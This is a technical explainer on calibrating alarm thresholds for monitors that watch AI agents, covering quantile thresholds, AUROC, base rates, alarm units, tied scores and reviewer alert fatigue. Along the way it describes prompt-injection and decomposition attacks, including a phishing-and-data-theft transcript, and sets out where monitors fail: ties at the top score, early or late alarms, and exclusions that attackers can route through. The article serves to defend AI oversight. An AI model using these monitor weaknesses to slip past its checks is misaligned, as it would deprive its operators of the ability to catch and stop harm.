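# Setting alarm thresholds for AI agent monitors without a record of normal behaviour

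## What a threshold is and what a benign baseline provides

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an AI agent roughly as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling other software or sending messages. Because an agent can do damage before anyone notices, companies that run agents often add a monitor, a second program that reads what the agent does and scores how suspicious the behaviour is. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed number, called the threshold. According to Anthropic's safety guidance for Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, an alarm blocks the action or pauses it until the user approves. In other systems, an alarm may send the case to a human reviewer.

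Operators normally derive the threshold from a benign baseline, a sample of scores from harmless activity in the setting where the monitor will run. Operators of new kinds of agent often have no such sample, but they still need a threshold on the first day, because without one the monitor can rank behaviour but cannot raise an alarm. How well they can justify their choice depends partly on statistics and partly on how many alarms their staff can read.

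### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Many monitors are themselves language models. Under the monitor prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such monitors, the model gives a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means it is certain the agent did nothing suspicious, 100 means it is certain the agent did something unacceptable, and 50 means it has no idea. The prompt suggests treating the score as a probability, but an operator can't assume that it is one. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) notes that a classifier's score need not be a strict probability. A score of 60 may be routine for one monitor and very rare for another.

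A monitor can score a single action or a whole run. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of monitors for untrusted agents, scores the trajectory, which is the full sequence of the agent's tool actions and their results. Error rates mean little until the operator has chosen the unit for counting alarms, called the alarm unit, which can be one action, one session or one task.

The scores below are invented, and each covers one task. They come from two monitors, A and B, whose scores match on each of the ten harmless tasks and differ only on the harmful ones.

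| Tasks | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Ten harmless tasks, both monitors | 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 31, 46, 72 |
| Five harmful tasks, monitor A | 28, 55, 64, 81, 93 |
| Five harmful tasks, monitor B | 50, 55, 60, 64, 70 |

Suppose monitor A raises an alarm on any score above 50. One of the ten harmless tasks, the one that scored 72, triggers an alarm, as do four of the five harmful tasks. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless units that raise an alarm, here 10%. The detection rate is the share of harmful units that raise an alarm, here 80%. Technical papers usually call the first the false-positive rate and the second the true-positive rate, or recall. If the operator lowers the threshold to 25, monitor A catches all five harmful tasks but also flags three harmless ones. At 75, it raises no false alarms but catches only two of the harmful tasks.

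Precision is the share of alarms that are about real harm. At a threshold of 50 it is four out of five, but this is higher than a monitor would usually achieve on a working agent, because a third of the tasks in the table are harmful. The share of all units that are harmful, called the base rate, is usually tiny for a working agent, and a lower base rate means lower precision.

### The quantile recipe

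The usual way to set a threshold starts from an alarm budget, the largest false-alarm rate or number of alarms the operator can afford. The operator collects harmless examples (the calibration set), scores them, sorts the scores and picks the value that leaves the chosen share above it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

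τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C }

Here τ is the threshold, α is the false-alarm budget expressed as a rate, C is the calibration set, and s(x) is the score of example x. With the ten harmless tasks above and a budget of 10%, τ is 46. Only one task, which scored 72, is above the threshold.

The calculation uses no harmful examples. This is a great practical advantage, because real cases of agents doing harm are scarce, but it means the recipe controls false alarms without guaranteeing detection. It would have set the threshold at 46 even if the monitor had given every harmful task a score of 5.

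Tied scores are a smaller problem. If many harmless tasks have the same score, no threshold can separate them, and the operator may be unable to achieve the chosen false alarm rate. *PreAct-Bench* prompts the monitor to avoid favouring multiples of 5 and 10, which should reduce ties. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, so that ties lead to too few false alarms rather than too many.

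The size of the calibration set also limits how finely the operator can set the false alarm rate. Ten examples allow only steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse for a 1% threshold. Finally, the method assumes that future harmless activity will resemble the calibration set. If it does not, the actual false alarm rate may differ from the one the operator chose.

### Why AUROC cannot supply the number

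Studies of monitors often report a single figure, AUROC, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

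The five harmful and ten harmless tasks in the table make 50 pairs of one harmful and one harmless task. Under monitor A, the harmful task with a score of 28 scores higher than seven harmless ones, the 55 and the 64 are each higher than nine, and the 81 and the 93 are higher than all ten. The harmful task therefore scores higher in 45 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Under monitor B, each harmful task scores higher than nine harmless ones, so the total is again 45 and the AUROC is also 0.90.

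The two monitors still suit different operators. At a threshold of 46, with one false alarm in ten, monitor B catches all five harmful tasks and monitor A catches four. At 72, with no false alarms, monitor A catches two and monitor B catches none. AUROC does not reflect this difference. It also does not reflect the scale of the scores, because it depends only on their order. If monitor A halved all its scores, its AUROC would stay at 0.90, but the right threshold for a 10% false-alarm budget would drop from 46 to 23.

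Howard and colleagues warn that the area under the ROC curve does not indicate which threshold to use. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows two curves with the same area, but with false alarms capped at 10%, one reaches 80% detection and the other 50%. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) argues that the problem is worst for detectors of rare events, because their users care only about the part of the curve where false alarms are few.

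Tehabsim and colleagues recently tested detectors that check a language model's internal state for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model produce what it would normally refuse. Against one family of jailbreaks on Llama-3, one detector had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. On Llama-2, the same detector caught 11% of that family's attacks at a measured false-alarm rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%, so a small error in setting the threshold could make it miss most of them.

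For agents rather than chat prompts, Gao used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 harmful cases at its 5% setting. The comparison is a little unfair to the monitor because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts and the detection rate over sets of ten attempts at the same case. Gao also retuned a second monitor, which predicts refusals, for the low false-alarm region. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results before retuning it and treats the finding as exploratory, but one case is enough to show that a monitor can become more useful while its AUROC falls.

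### Four ways to lack a baseline

"We have no baseline" can describe four positions, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

If the agent has not run yet, there are no scores to sort. The British banks NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were in roughly this position with retail customers in December 2025. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that they were still preparing trials of financial agents with the regulator. An operator can have staff write harmless test tasks and score those, but they may look quite different from customers' real tasks.

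An operator can also lack a benign baseline when the agent is already running, because nobody has labelled what it does. The operator then has plenty of scores but doesn't know which came from harmless activity. An operator who sets the threshold at a quantile of these scores counts any harmful activity among them as normal. Even a large AI company can lack these labels. Anthropic studied 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and could not determine whether the financial trades among them took place. It believed that many apparent data thefts were evaluations. It also had no reliable way to group separate requests into sessions, so it could not have counted alarms per session even with perfect labels.

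A third operator has plenty of harmless, labelled examples, but they come from a different product, different users or a different kind of task, and the operator has no reason to think the scores carry over. Applying a threshold computed in one domain to activity in another is called threshold transfer, and it can fail even between two sets of ordinary chat prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions and then applied them to prompts from real users. Their main detector's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. A sample of 200 is small, and chance alone could have pushed the rate to about 9%. But false alarms were lower when they drew an equally small calibration set from real users' prompts, which suggests that the source of the examples mattered more than their number.

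In the remaining case, the harmless examples come from the right setting and are correctly labelled, but too few are independent of one another. A raw count can then greatly overstate how much evidence there is. In Gao's test of a browser agent working in customer-management software, 173 runs produced 2,237 scored actions. Because actions within a run resemble each other, as do runs built from the same task template, Gao counted templates instead. The calibration set held only 23 independent harmless ones. The quantile recipe can still produce a threshold from 23 scores, but Gao wanted 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within budget. That was too few for a budget of 5% or even 10%, so the procedure set no threshold.

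These positions overlap in practice. An agent in its first week has unlabelled activity and not much of it.

### Why three kinds of agent have no record

Coding agents have the longest record. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and finance and e-commerce no more than a few per cent each. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief. Browser, financial and build-pipeline agents are newer, at least as products that act without a person approving each step.

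A browser agent reads web pages, clicks links, types and fills in forms, using accounts the user has already logged into. Its characteristic danger is prompt injection, in which a page or an email hides instructions meant for the agent. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, began as a pilot in 2025. Since its general release in 2026, it has been able to act without the user approving every step, and a classifier now checks each action first, using the same mechanism as the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with these safeguards on, at most 0.3% of test attacks succeeded against Anthropic's recent models. It gives no figure for how often the classifier stops harmless browsing, which a benign baseline would provide.

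Financial agents might move idle cash to a better account, adjust a portfolio or pay for shopping. Banks have enormous records of harmless transactions, but people made them. Anti-money-laundering systems are built on the assumption that a human is behind every payment, and their rules are set around human thresholds (Payment Expert, 2026). *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders make the same complaint about banks' fraud and identity controls. By September a group of global banks was warning that shopping agents could expose customers' card details, according to *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026). *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and others were still piloting controls for agents' payments in November.

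Build-pipeline agents work inside CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automated system that tests and releases software. They sort incoming bug reports, investigate failed builds and keep documentation up to date. GitHub (2026) opened a technical preview of its version, Agentic Workflows, on 13 February and announced the public preview on 11 June. Pipelines keep good logs, but most of them record scripts with fixed steps. An agent follows instructions in ordinary language and chooses its own steps, so the old logs are a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

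### A running example

The calculations that follow use one example with invented numbers. A company launches a browser agent that handles 2,000 tasks a day. Its monitor checks 12 actions per task, close to the average of about 13 per run in Gao's browser test, and its reviewers can examine 20 alarms a day. The company assumes that 1 task in 10,000 involves real harm, a rate that a real operator would also have to guess.

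They imply 24,000 scores a day and, on average, one harmful task every five days. The company has no scores at launch. By the end of the first day it has 24,000 unlabelled scores from only 2,000 tasks.

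## How rare harm and repeated checks multiply false alarms

Before its agent handles any tasks, the company in the running example can estimate roughly how many true and false alarms its reviewers will see. Suppose the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, both counted per task. On an average day the agent handles 2,000 tasks, of which 0.2 are harmful, so the monitor raises 0.16 true alarms a day, or about one every six days. It also raises about 20 false alarms a day, from 1% of the harmless tasks. The reviewers can just about examine them all, but only one alarm in 126 is about real harm, a precision of about 0.8%.

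### The precision formula

The same arithmetic works for any monitor. Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. A share πd of all units is harmful and raises an alarm, and a share (1 − π)f is harmless and raises one anyway. Precision is the harmful part of that total:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is often easier to use in the form of odds:

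odds of harm after an alarm = odds of harm before it × d/f

In the example, d/f is 80, so an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 80. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so even this strong evidence raises them to only about 1 to 125.

When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does. If the company's monitor caught every harmful task instead of 80% of them, precision would rise from 0.8% to 1.0%. If it still caught 80% but its false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, precision would rise to 7.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,500 harmless tasks.

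*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people find such results surprising. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging the result by the test's accuracy alone.

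### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson studied intrusion detection, in which programs search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small installation with a few dozen computers and users that produces about a million audit records a day. Attackers attempt one or two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. With two intrusions, about 20 of the million records contain such traces, or 2 in 100,000.

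Even a detector that catches every hostile record then needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two in three of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of hostile records, 58% of its alarms are real at that rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

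Axelsson then compared this requirement with the few published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. A few came close to the target. However, he suspected that the largest test, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic behind them. A detector with a narrow definition of normal traffic would perform better in such a test than in use.

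The argument has three premises that an operator of AI agents should check. One is that the base rate is known. Axelsson had no measurements of it and calls his probabilities subjective. He assumed two intrusions a day. If there were only one every five days, the share of alarms that are real would fall from two in three to one in six, even for a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

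The formula uses long-run shares, so it does not need the records to be independent, but its answer depends on what the operator counts. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 records, a million records a day produce ten false alarms, against 20 true ones from the two intrusions. A security officer who treats all the records of one intrusion as a single case has two real cases and up to ten false ones. If the false alarms are scattered enough to make ten separate cases, precision is 17% instead of 67%. Axelsson avoids the problem by bundling every ten records into one event, which leaves 100,000 events and one false alarm a day. He admits that the choice of unit needs more study.

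The formula also assumes the same base rate every day, but attackers can choose when to act. Suppose the company's harmful tasks all come from a planted web page that hijacks 50 tasks on one day and none on the other 249. The average is still 1 in 10,000 and the long-run precision is still 0.8%. On the day of the attack, the monitor raises 40 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so two alarms in three are real. On every other day, all of them are false. An attacker can also choose a time when guards are used to false alarms, a trick that Axelsson traces to 1948 advice about burglar alarms. Attackers can change their methods too, and in the DARPA test, detection rates dropped sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

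When harm is spread unevenly over time, precision can be much higher on a particular day, but this does not help an operator choose a threshold for days when nothing is known to be wrong.

### When the base rate is unknown

An operator with a new kind of agent may not know whether harm affects one task in a thousand or one in a million. The table keeps the company's 2,000 daily tasks, 1% false-alarm rate and 80% detection rate, and varies only the base rate of harm.

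| Base rate | Harmful tasks a day | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 160 | 18 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 20 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 20 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.0016 | 20 | 0.008% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes with the base rate of harm, so the company can plan its reviewers' workload without knowing the base rate, provided it knows the false-alarm rate. But once harm is rare, precision falls in proportion to the base rate. A company that can't estimate the base rate to within a factor of 100 therefore can't estimate precision to within a factor of 100 either.

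An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 80, so at least half of the alarms will be real only if at least 1 in 81 tasks is harmful. If a company is confident that harm is rarer than that, it knows that most of its alarms will be false, even if it can't estimate how many.

Reviewing alarms slowly narrows the range of possible base rates. After 30 days the reviewers will have examined about 600 alarms. They should have found around 48 real cases if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and about five if it is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, the most likely number is none, so reviewers who find no real cases in a month can't tell which of these two rates is correct. These figures assume a detection rate of 80%. If the detection rate is unknown, a month with no real cases may mean that the agent did no harm or that the monitor missed it.

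The absence of an alarm is less reassuring than it seems, because almost all tasks are harmless anyway. In the running example, 99.998% of tasks that raise no alarm are harmless, compared with 99.99% of all tasks.

Researchers who report precision have to assume a base rate, usually one far higher than an operator would tolerate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector of failed agent runs and reports precision between about 0.97 and 0.99. But 144 of the 165 runs were failures, and the paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic rates. A monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 98% on that mixture and 0.08% at the company's base rate of 1 in 10,000.

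Benchmarks with lower base rates have a milder version of the same problem. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set of coding-agent runs in which 8.1% go rogue. At that rate, a detector that catches 95.4% of rogue runs and raises false alarms on 5.6% of the others has a precision of 60%. If 1 in 1,000 runs went rogue, its precision would be 1.7%, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 0.17%. *StepShield* calls 8.1% conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates of 24% and more, but those benchmarks were built to study failure, so their rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

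*PreAct-Bench* uses a base rate of 8%, which is a figure for malicious user requests, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often a model misbehaves. It considers a monitor informative if its precision is at least 70% and it misses no more than 25% of cases. No model it tested balanced the two well enough for reliable use. At an 8% base rate, a monitor that catches 75% of cases can meet that standard while flagging 2.8% of harmless cases. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it could flag only about 0.003% of them, nearly 900 times fewer.

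OpenAI's monitoring of tens of millions of internal coding runs produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest severity, according to IT Brief UK. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, and many came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. The base rate of harm remains unknown because nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed. But false alarms at moderate severity must have occurred in far fewer than 1% of runs, since a 1% rate would have produced at least 100,000 alerts. It is unknown how much detection OpenAI gave up to achieve this.

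### From checks to tasks

So far the 1% false-alarm rate has applied to whole tasks. But the company's monitor checks every action, and a task contains about 12 actions. If the company sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless *actions* score above it, the 24,000 checks in a day produce about 240 false alarms, twelve times as many as the reviewers can examine.

Some of those alarms may fall in the same task. To find out how many tasks raise at least one, start from the chance that a harmless task raises none. If each check has a false-alarm rate p, it stays quiet with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all stay quiet with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate per task is therefore:

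1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao calculates this for a 5% false alarm rate per check. A task with five checks raises a false alarm 22.6% of the time, one with ten checks 40.1%, and one with twenty 64.2%. For the company's 1% rate and 12 checks per task, the formula gives 11.4%, or about 227 harmless tasks flagged a day.

Checks within a task are rarely independent, since an agent that visits an odd-looking website may take several odd-looking actions there. But the false-alarm rate per task always lies between p and np. It equals p when every task that raises one false alarm raises one at every check, and np when no task raises more than one. For the company, this range is 1% to 12%, or 20 to 240 tasks a day. The company can't work out where it falls in that range from a false-alarm rate measured on single actions, and Gao points out that more such measurements would not help.

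To keep the false-alarm rate per task at 1%, the company can solve the formula for the rate per check. With 12 independent checks, that rate is about 0.084%. If the company prefers not to assume independence, it can divide 1% by 12, which gives 0.083%. This limit is almost the same as the first, but it is much stricter than necessary when the checks are strongly related. If all 12 checks always gave the same result, only 0.083% of harmless tasks would raise an alarm, fewer than two a day. Reviewers would be idle most of the time, and the monitor would miss harmful tasks that a lower threshold would have caught.

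Some tasks are also much longer than the average of 12 actions, and these raise false alarms more often. If each check has a 0.084% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a task of three actions raises a false alarm about 0.25% of the time and a task of 50 actions about 4% of the time. Users who give the agent long tasks would get most of the interruptions.

It is better to avoid the conversion by applying the quantile recipe to the highest score of each harmless task. This works because a task raises an alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold. Each task then contributes one number, so it no longer matters how the checks inside it are related. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this method as the basis for a statistical guarantee on false alarms. The method still requires future tasks to resemble the calibration set, including in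 length.

Their experiments use a different kind of monitor, which estimates after each step how likely an agent's answer is to be correct. A false alarm therefore means flagging a run that would have succeeded. On the HotpotQA question set, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%, much higher than a safety monitor could use. A simple rule that flagged a run whenever its estimated chance of success fell below 40% had a false-alarm rate of 60% and caught 84% of the failures. A threshold on each run's most suspicious score reduced the false-alarm rate to 12% but caught only 36% of the failures.

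Sadhuka and colleagues recovered most of the loss by replacing the raw score with a ratio that compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. Setting the threshold on the highest value of this ratio gave 31% false alarms and caught 78% of the failures. The method has to learn the ratio from labelled examples of both kinds of run, so a new operator without harmful examples can set a threshold on the highest raw score but can't use the ratio.

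Even a whole run may be too small a unit. If the system retries failed tasks, one user request can produce several runs, each with its own chance of a false alarm. The operator should choose the unit that an alarm affects, whether that is a case a reviewer has to read or a customer whose task stops.

### Tied scores set a floor

An operator can lower the false-alarm rate per check to 0.084% only if some threshold achieves that rate, and with tied scores there may be no such threshold. If 5% of harmless tasks receive the highest possible score, the operator can either flag all of them, for a false-alarm rate of at least 5%, or flag nothing.

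In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors that score an agent's conversation from 1 to 10. In the benchmark's prompt injection transcripts, the agent obeys a planted instruction in the harmful cases and ignores it in the harmless ones. One monitor, which read the whole conversation and judged what it was about, gave the top score to 63% of these harmless transcripts because it reacted to the planted instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. Even a threshold at the top score would exceed a limit of 10% false alarms, so the monitor had no usable threshold.

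An operator who follows the quantile recipe gets no warning of this. If the monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, the recipe sets the threshold at the top score and the monitor never raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is then zero, which is within budget, but the detection rate is also zero.

Taking the highest score in each task makes ties at the top score more common. If only 0.5% of harmless actions get the top score, and the checks are independent, 5.8% of tasks with 12 harmless actions will contain at least one. A monitor that looks usable on single actions may therefore have no threshold that meets a 1% false alarm budget per task.

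Averaging several scores from the model allows finer thresholds if the scores vary. Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested averaged five scores, which allows steps of 0.2 instead of whole points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only one whole-number score per check, so there was no usable threshold between 9 and 10. On attacks that users had split into innocent-looking requests, a threshold of 9 gave about 14% false alarms, while a threshold of 10 gave none and caught 55% of the harmful transcripts. Averaging doesn't help with a harmless transcript that gets a 10 every time.

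Changing the question the monitor is asked can help more. When Pramod and colleagues showed the same model the same conversations but asked it to judge only the agent's latest action, its AUROC on prompt injections rose from 0.52 to 0.985, and it caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts within the 10% budget. At a stricter budget of 2%, however, five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type in their main comparison had no usable threshold.

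An operator can look for this floor without labels. If harm is very rare, nearly all the tasks with the top score on the first day are harmless, so the share of that day's tasks with the top score is a good estimate of the lowest false-alarm rate available. It also helps to count the distinct scores. In one configuration, Pramod and colleagues found that a model was using up its output allowance before it wrote a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. The number of distinct scores had dropped from 303 to 10, and the monitor was doing no better than guessing.

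### Alarms at the wrong moment

Repeated checks also inflate the detection rate. Suppose a harmful task has 11 harmless actions and one harmful action, which the monitor never flags. If the monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate on each harmless action, and the checks are independent, it will still raise an alarm on 43% of such tasks. A study that counts any alarm in a harmful task as a detection would report a 43% detection rate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.084% per check, that figure falls below 1%, so the effect matters most for monitors with loose thresholds.

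Pramod and colleagues therefore consider when the monitor raises an alarm. They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it makes the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one of their transcripts, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in to a company's system, and emails the stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. The harm window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 71 would come after the theft, while an alarm at message 1 could not be based on anything the agent did wrong.

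That transcript records a decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The table shows how four monitors, all built on Gemma 4 26B, performed on such attacks. Pramod and colleagues set each threshold in advance using 58 harmless transcripts, aiming for a false alarm rate of 10%.

| What the monitor does | False-alarm rate | First alarm too early | First alarm in the window | First alarm too late | No alarm |
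|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts quotations from the conversation, then scores them | 8.0% | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Sees only the current message and judges the action in it | 8.6% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Sees the conversation and judges the latest action | 13.0% | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Sees the conversation and judges its overall intent | 8.0% | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

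The last monitor raises an alarm on nearly 94% of the attacks, which is very good by the usual measure. However, its first alarm falls inside the window in fewer than 4% of the attacks. Thresholds chosen afterwards for the best timing raised the figures, but no monitor on this model exceeded 50%.

Something in the attacks must have triggered the last monitor's early alarms, because that monitor flagged only 8% of harmless transcripts at the same threshold. The trigger was often the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms from three monitors, and 18 came while the agent was preparing the attack, for instance by drafting the phishing email. Many operators would want an alarm at that point. The position of the window is also uncertain, because a language model chose where it opens. When a second model did the same for 40 transcripts,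 it chose exactly the same message in 27.

The timing problem remains, and it also appears in other data. Felicia and colleagues tested a detector with 847 fixed patterns on coding agents. It flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but only 23% of those alarms came within three steps after the agent first went wrong, about the share expected from random timing. More than three-quarters came before the agent had done anything wrong. An operator who blocks the agent at such an alarm may prevent the harm, but harmless runs that begin the same way would trigger the same alarm. A reviewer who receives the alarm instead sees ordinary work and may let the agent continue.

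An agent's refusal to do harm can also trigger false alarms, and most calibration sets contain no such refusals. Pramod and colleagues rewrote the harmful transcripts so that the agent refused just before it would first have done harm. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models, far above the 10% they were set to allow. An operator who calibrates only on ordinary tasks will not expect these alarms. Whether they count as false depends on the monitor's purpose, since the agent did nothing wrong but the user may have been trying to commit fraud.

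How many of the browser agent's true alarms arrive in time depends on the kind of attack. In a prompt injection, the agent usually obeys the planted instruction in a single step, and the window is typically two messages long. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action raised its first alarm inside that window in 94% of cases, so nearly all of the company's 0.16 true alarms a day could arrive in time. If the harmful tasks were decomposition attacks and the company used the best monitor in the table, about 41% of the true alarms would fall inside the window. That would be one timely alarm every 15 days, among roughly 300 false ones.

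## What too many alarms do to reviewers

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per task, the company's monitor gives its reviewers about 125 false alarms for every real one. An alarm about real harm helps only if somebody opens it and judges it correctly, which the calculations so far have assumed. Security staff call the danger at this step alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines it as beginning when any of three quantities exceeds what the organisation can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious, or the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift.

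People usually use "alarm fatigue" to cover three claims that need separate evidence: that reviewers get more alarms than they can examine, that frequent false alarms make their judgement worse, and that real attacks get through as a result. The evidence is strong for the first claim, mixed for the second and thin for the third.

### Overload in a working centre

Most of the evidence on overload comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses the records of a nine-person centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's network-monitoring tool raised 115,617,526 alerts over 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. It averaged about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December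 2020, by which time the centre had better rules and blocked some sources automatically.

Automatic blocking handled 45% of the later alerts, which left about 13,800 a day. If the nine staff had split these equally and spent one minute on each alert, each person would have needed more than 25 hours a day. They can't have read the alerts one by one, and the count excludes alerts from the centre's other tools.

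Staff in security operations centres also report overload. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 of them for *99% False Positives*. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. Twelve agreed that the number of alerts is overwhelming, and four disagreed. The sample is small and not random, because senior staff passed the questionnaire on to their own teams.

The company in the running example would have a much lighter load of 20 alarms a day, so any fatigue would have to come from how rarely an alarm is real.

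### Benign triggers

Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period, December 2020 to July 2022, by cause.

| Cause | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | An attacker got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | An attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | The alert matched its rule, but the activity was legitimate | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
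| Unknown | No clear cause | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The centre had three real attacks in 578 days. They produced the 1,114 alerts in the first row, and 1,101 of those came from one hijacked database server.

A "benign trigger" is an alarm that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. The term came from one of the 21 practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed in seven centres. For example, a tool may flag outdated versions of Java in a company that knowingly runs them. In Illinois, 2.7 million benign triggers came from outside firms that the centre had engaged to probe its network for weaknesses. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a staff member at the centre had set up without documenting it.

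In such cases the detector correctly found the behaviour it was built to find, but the information that makes the behaviour acceptable is elsewhere, for instance in a contract with a testing firm. Raising the threshold is therefore a poor remedy. Suppose the company's browser agent downloads every invoice in a customer's account and emails them to a new address. The customer may be changing accountants, or the agent may be following a planted instruction. A monitor that receives only the actions as input will give both cases the same score, so a threshold high enough to prevent an alarm in the first case will also prevent one in the second.

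If the harmless task that scored 72 in the first table was a benign trigger, raising the threshold enough to stop it from setting off an alarm would make monitor B lose all its detections.

Giving the monitor the missing context or writing a narrow exception for the known case is usually better. However, an attacker who uses the exempted route raises no alarm, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of collections of detection rules, reports that exclusions added to suppress false positives accumulate and persist. Until an exception is in place, the benign triggers it would cover belong in the calibration set, because they take up reviewers' time like any other false alarm. Once it is in place, the operator should recompute the threshold without those triggers, and may be able to lower it within the same alarm budget.

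Whether an alarm about a failed attack or an agent's refusal counts as false depends on what the operator wants the monitor to find.

### Why surveys disagree about false alerts

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, and their findings seem to contradict the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues. Fifteen of the 18 said that false positives were not a major problem in their centres. Far more of them complained about being unable to see all the devices on their networks than about false positives.

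Part of the explanation may be that all the participants adjusted their tools by hand when they met false positives, so they were describing only those that remained. One manager warned that eliminating every false positive would mean missing some real incidents. The other likely explanation is that people mean different things by "false positive". Alahmadi and colleagues found that practitioners distinguish false alarms from benign triggers, and that most of what they loosely call false positives are benign triggers. Someone who doesn't count benign triggers would therefore have far fewer false positives to report.

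In the Illinois data, the share of false alerts depends heavily on what counts as false. If only unexplained alerts count, the share is at most 24%. Including benign triggers brings it to 73%, and counting everything except a successful attack brings it to 99.99%.

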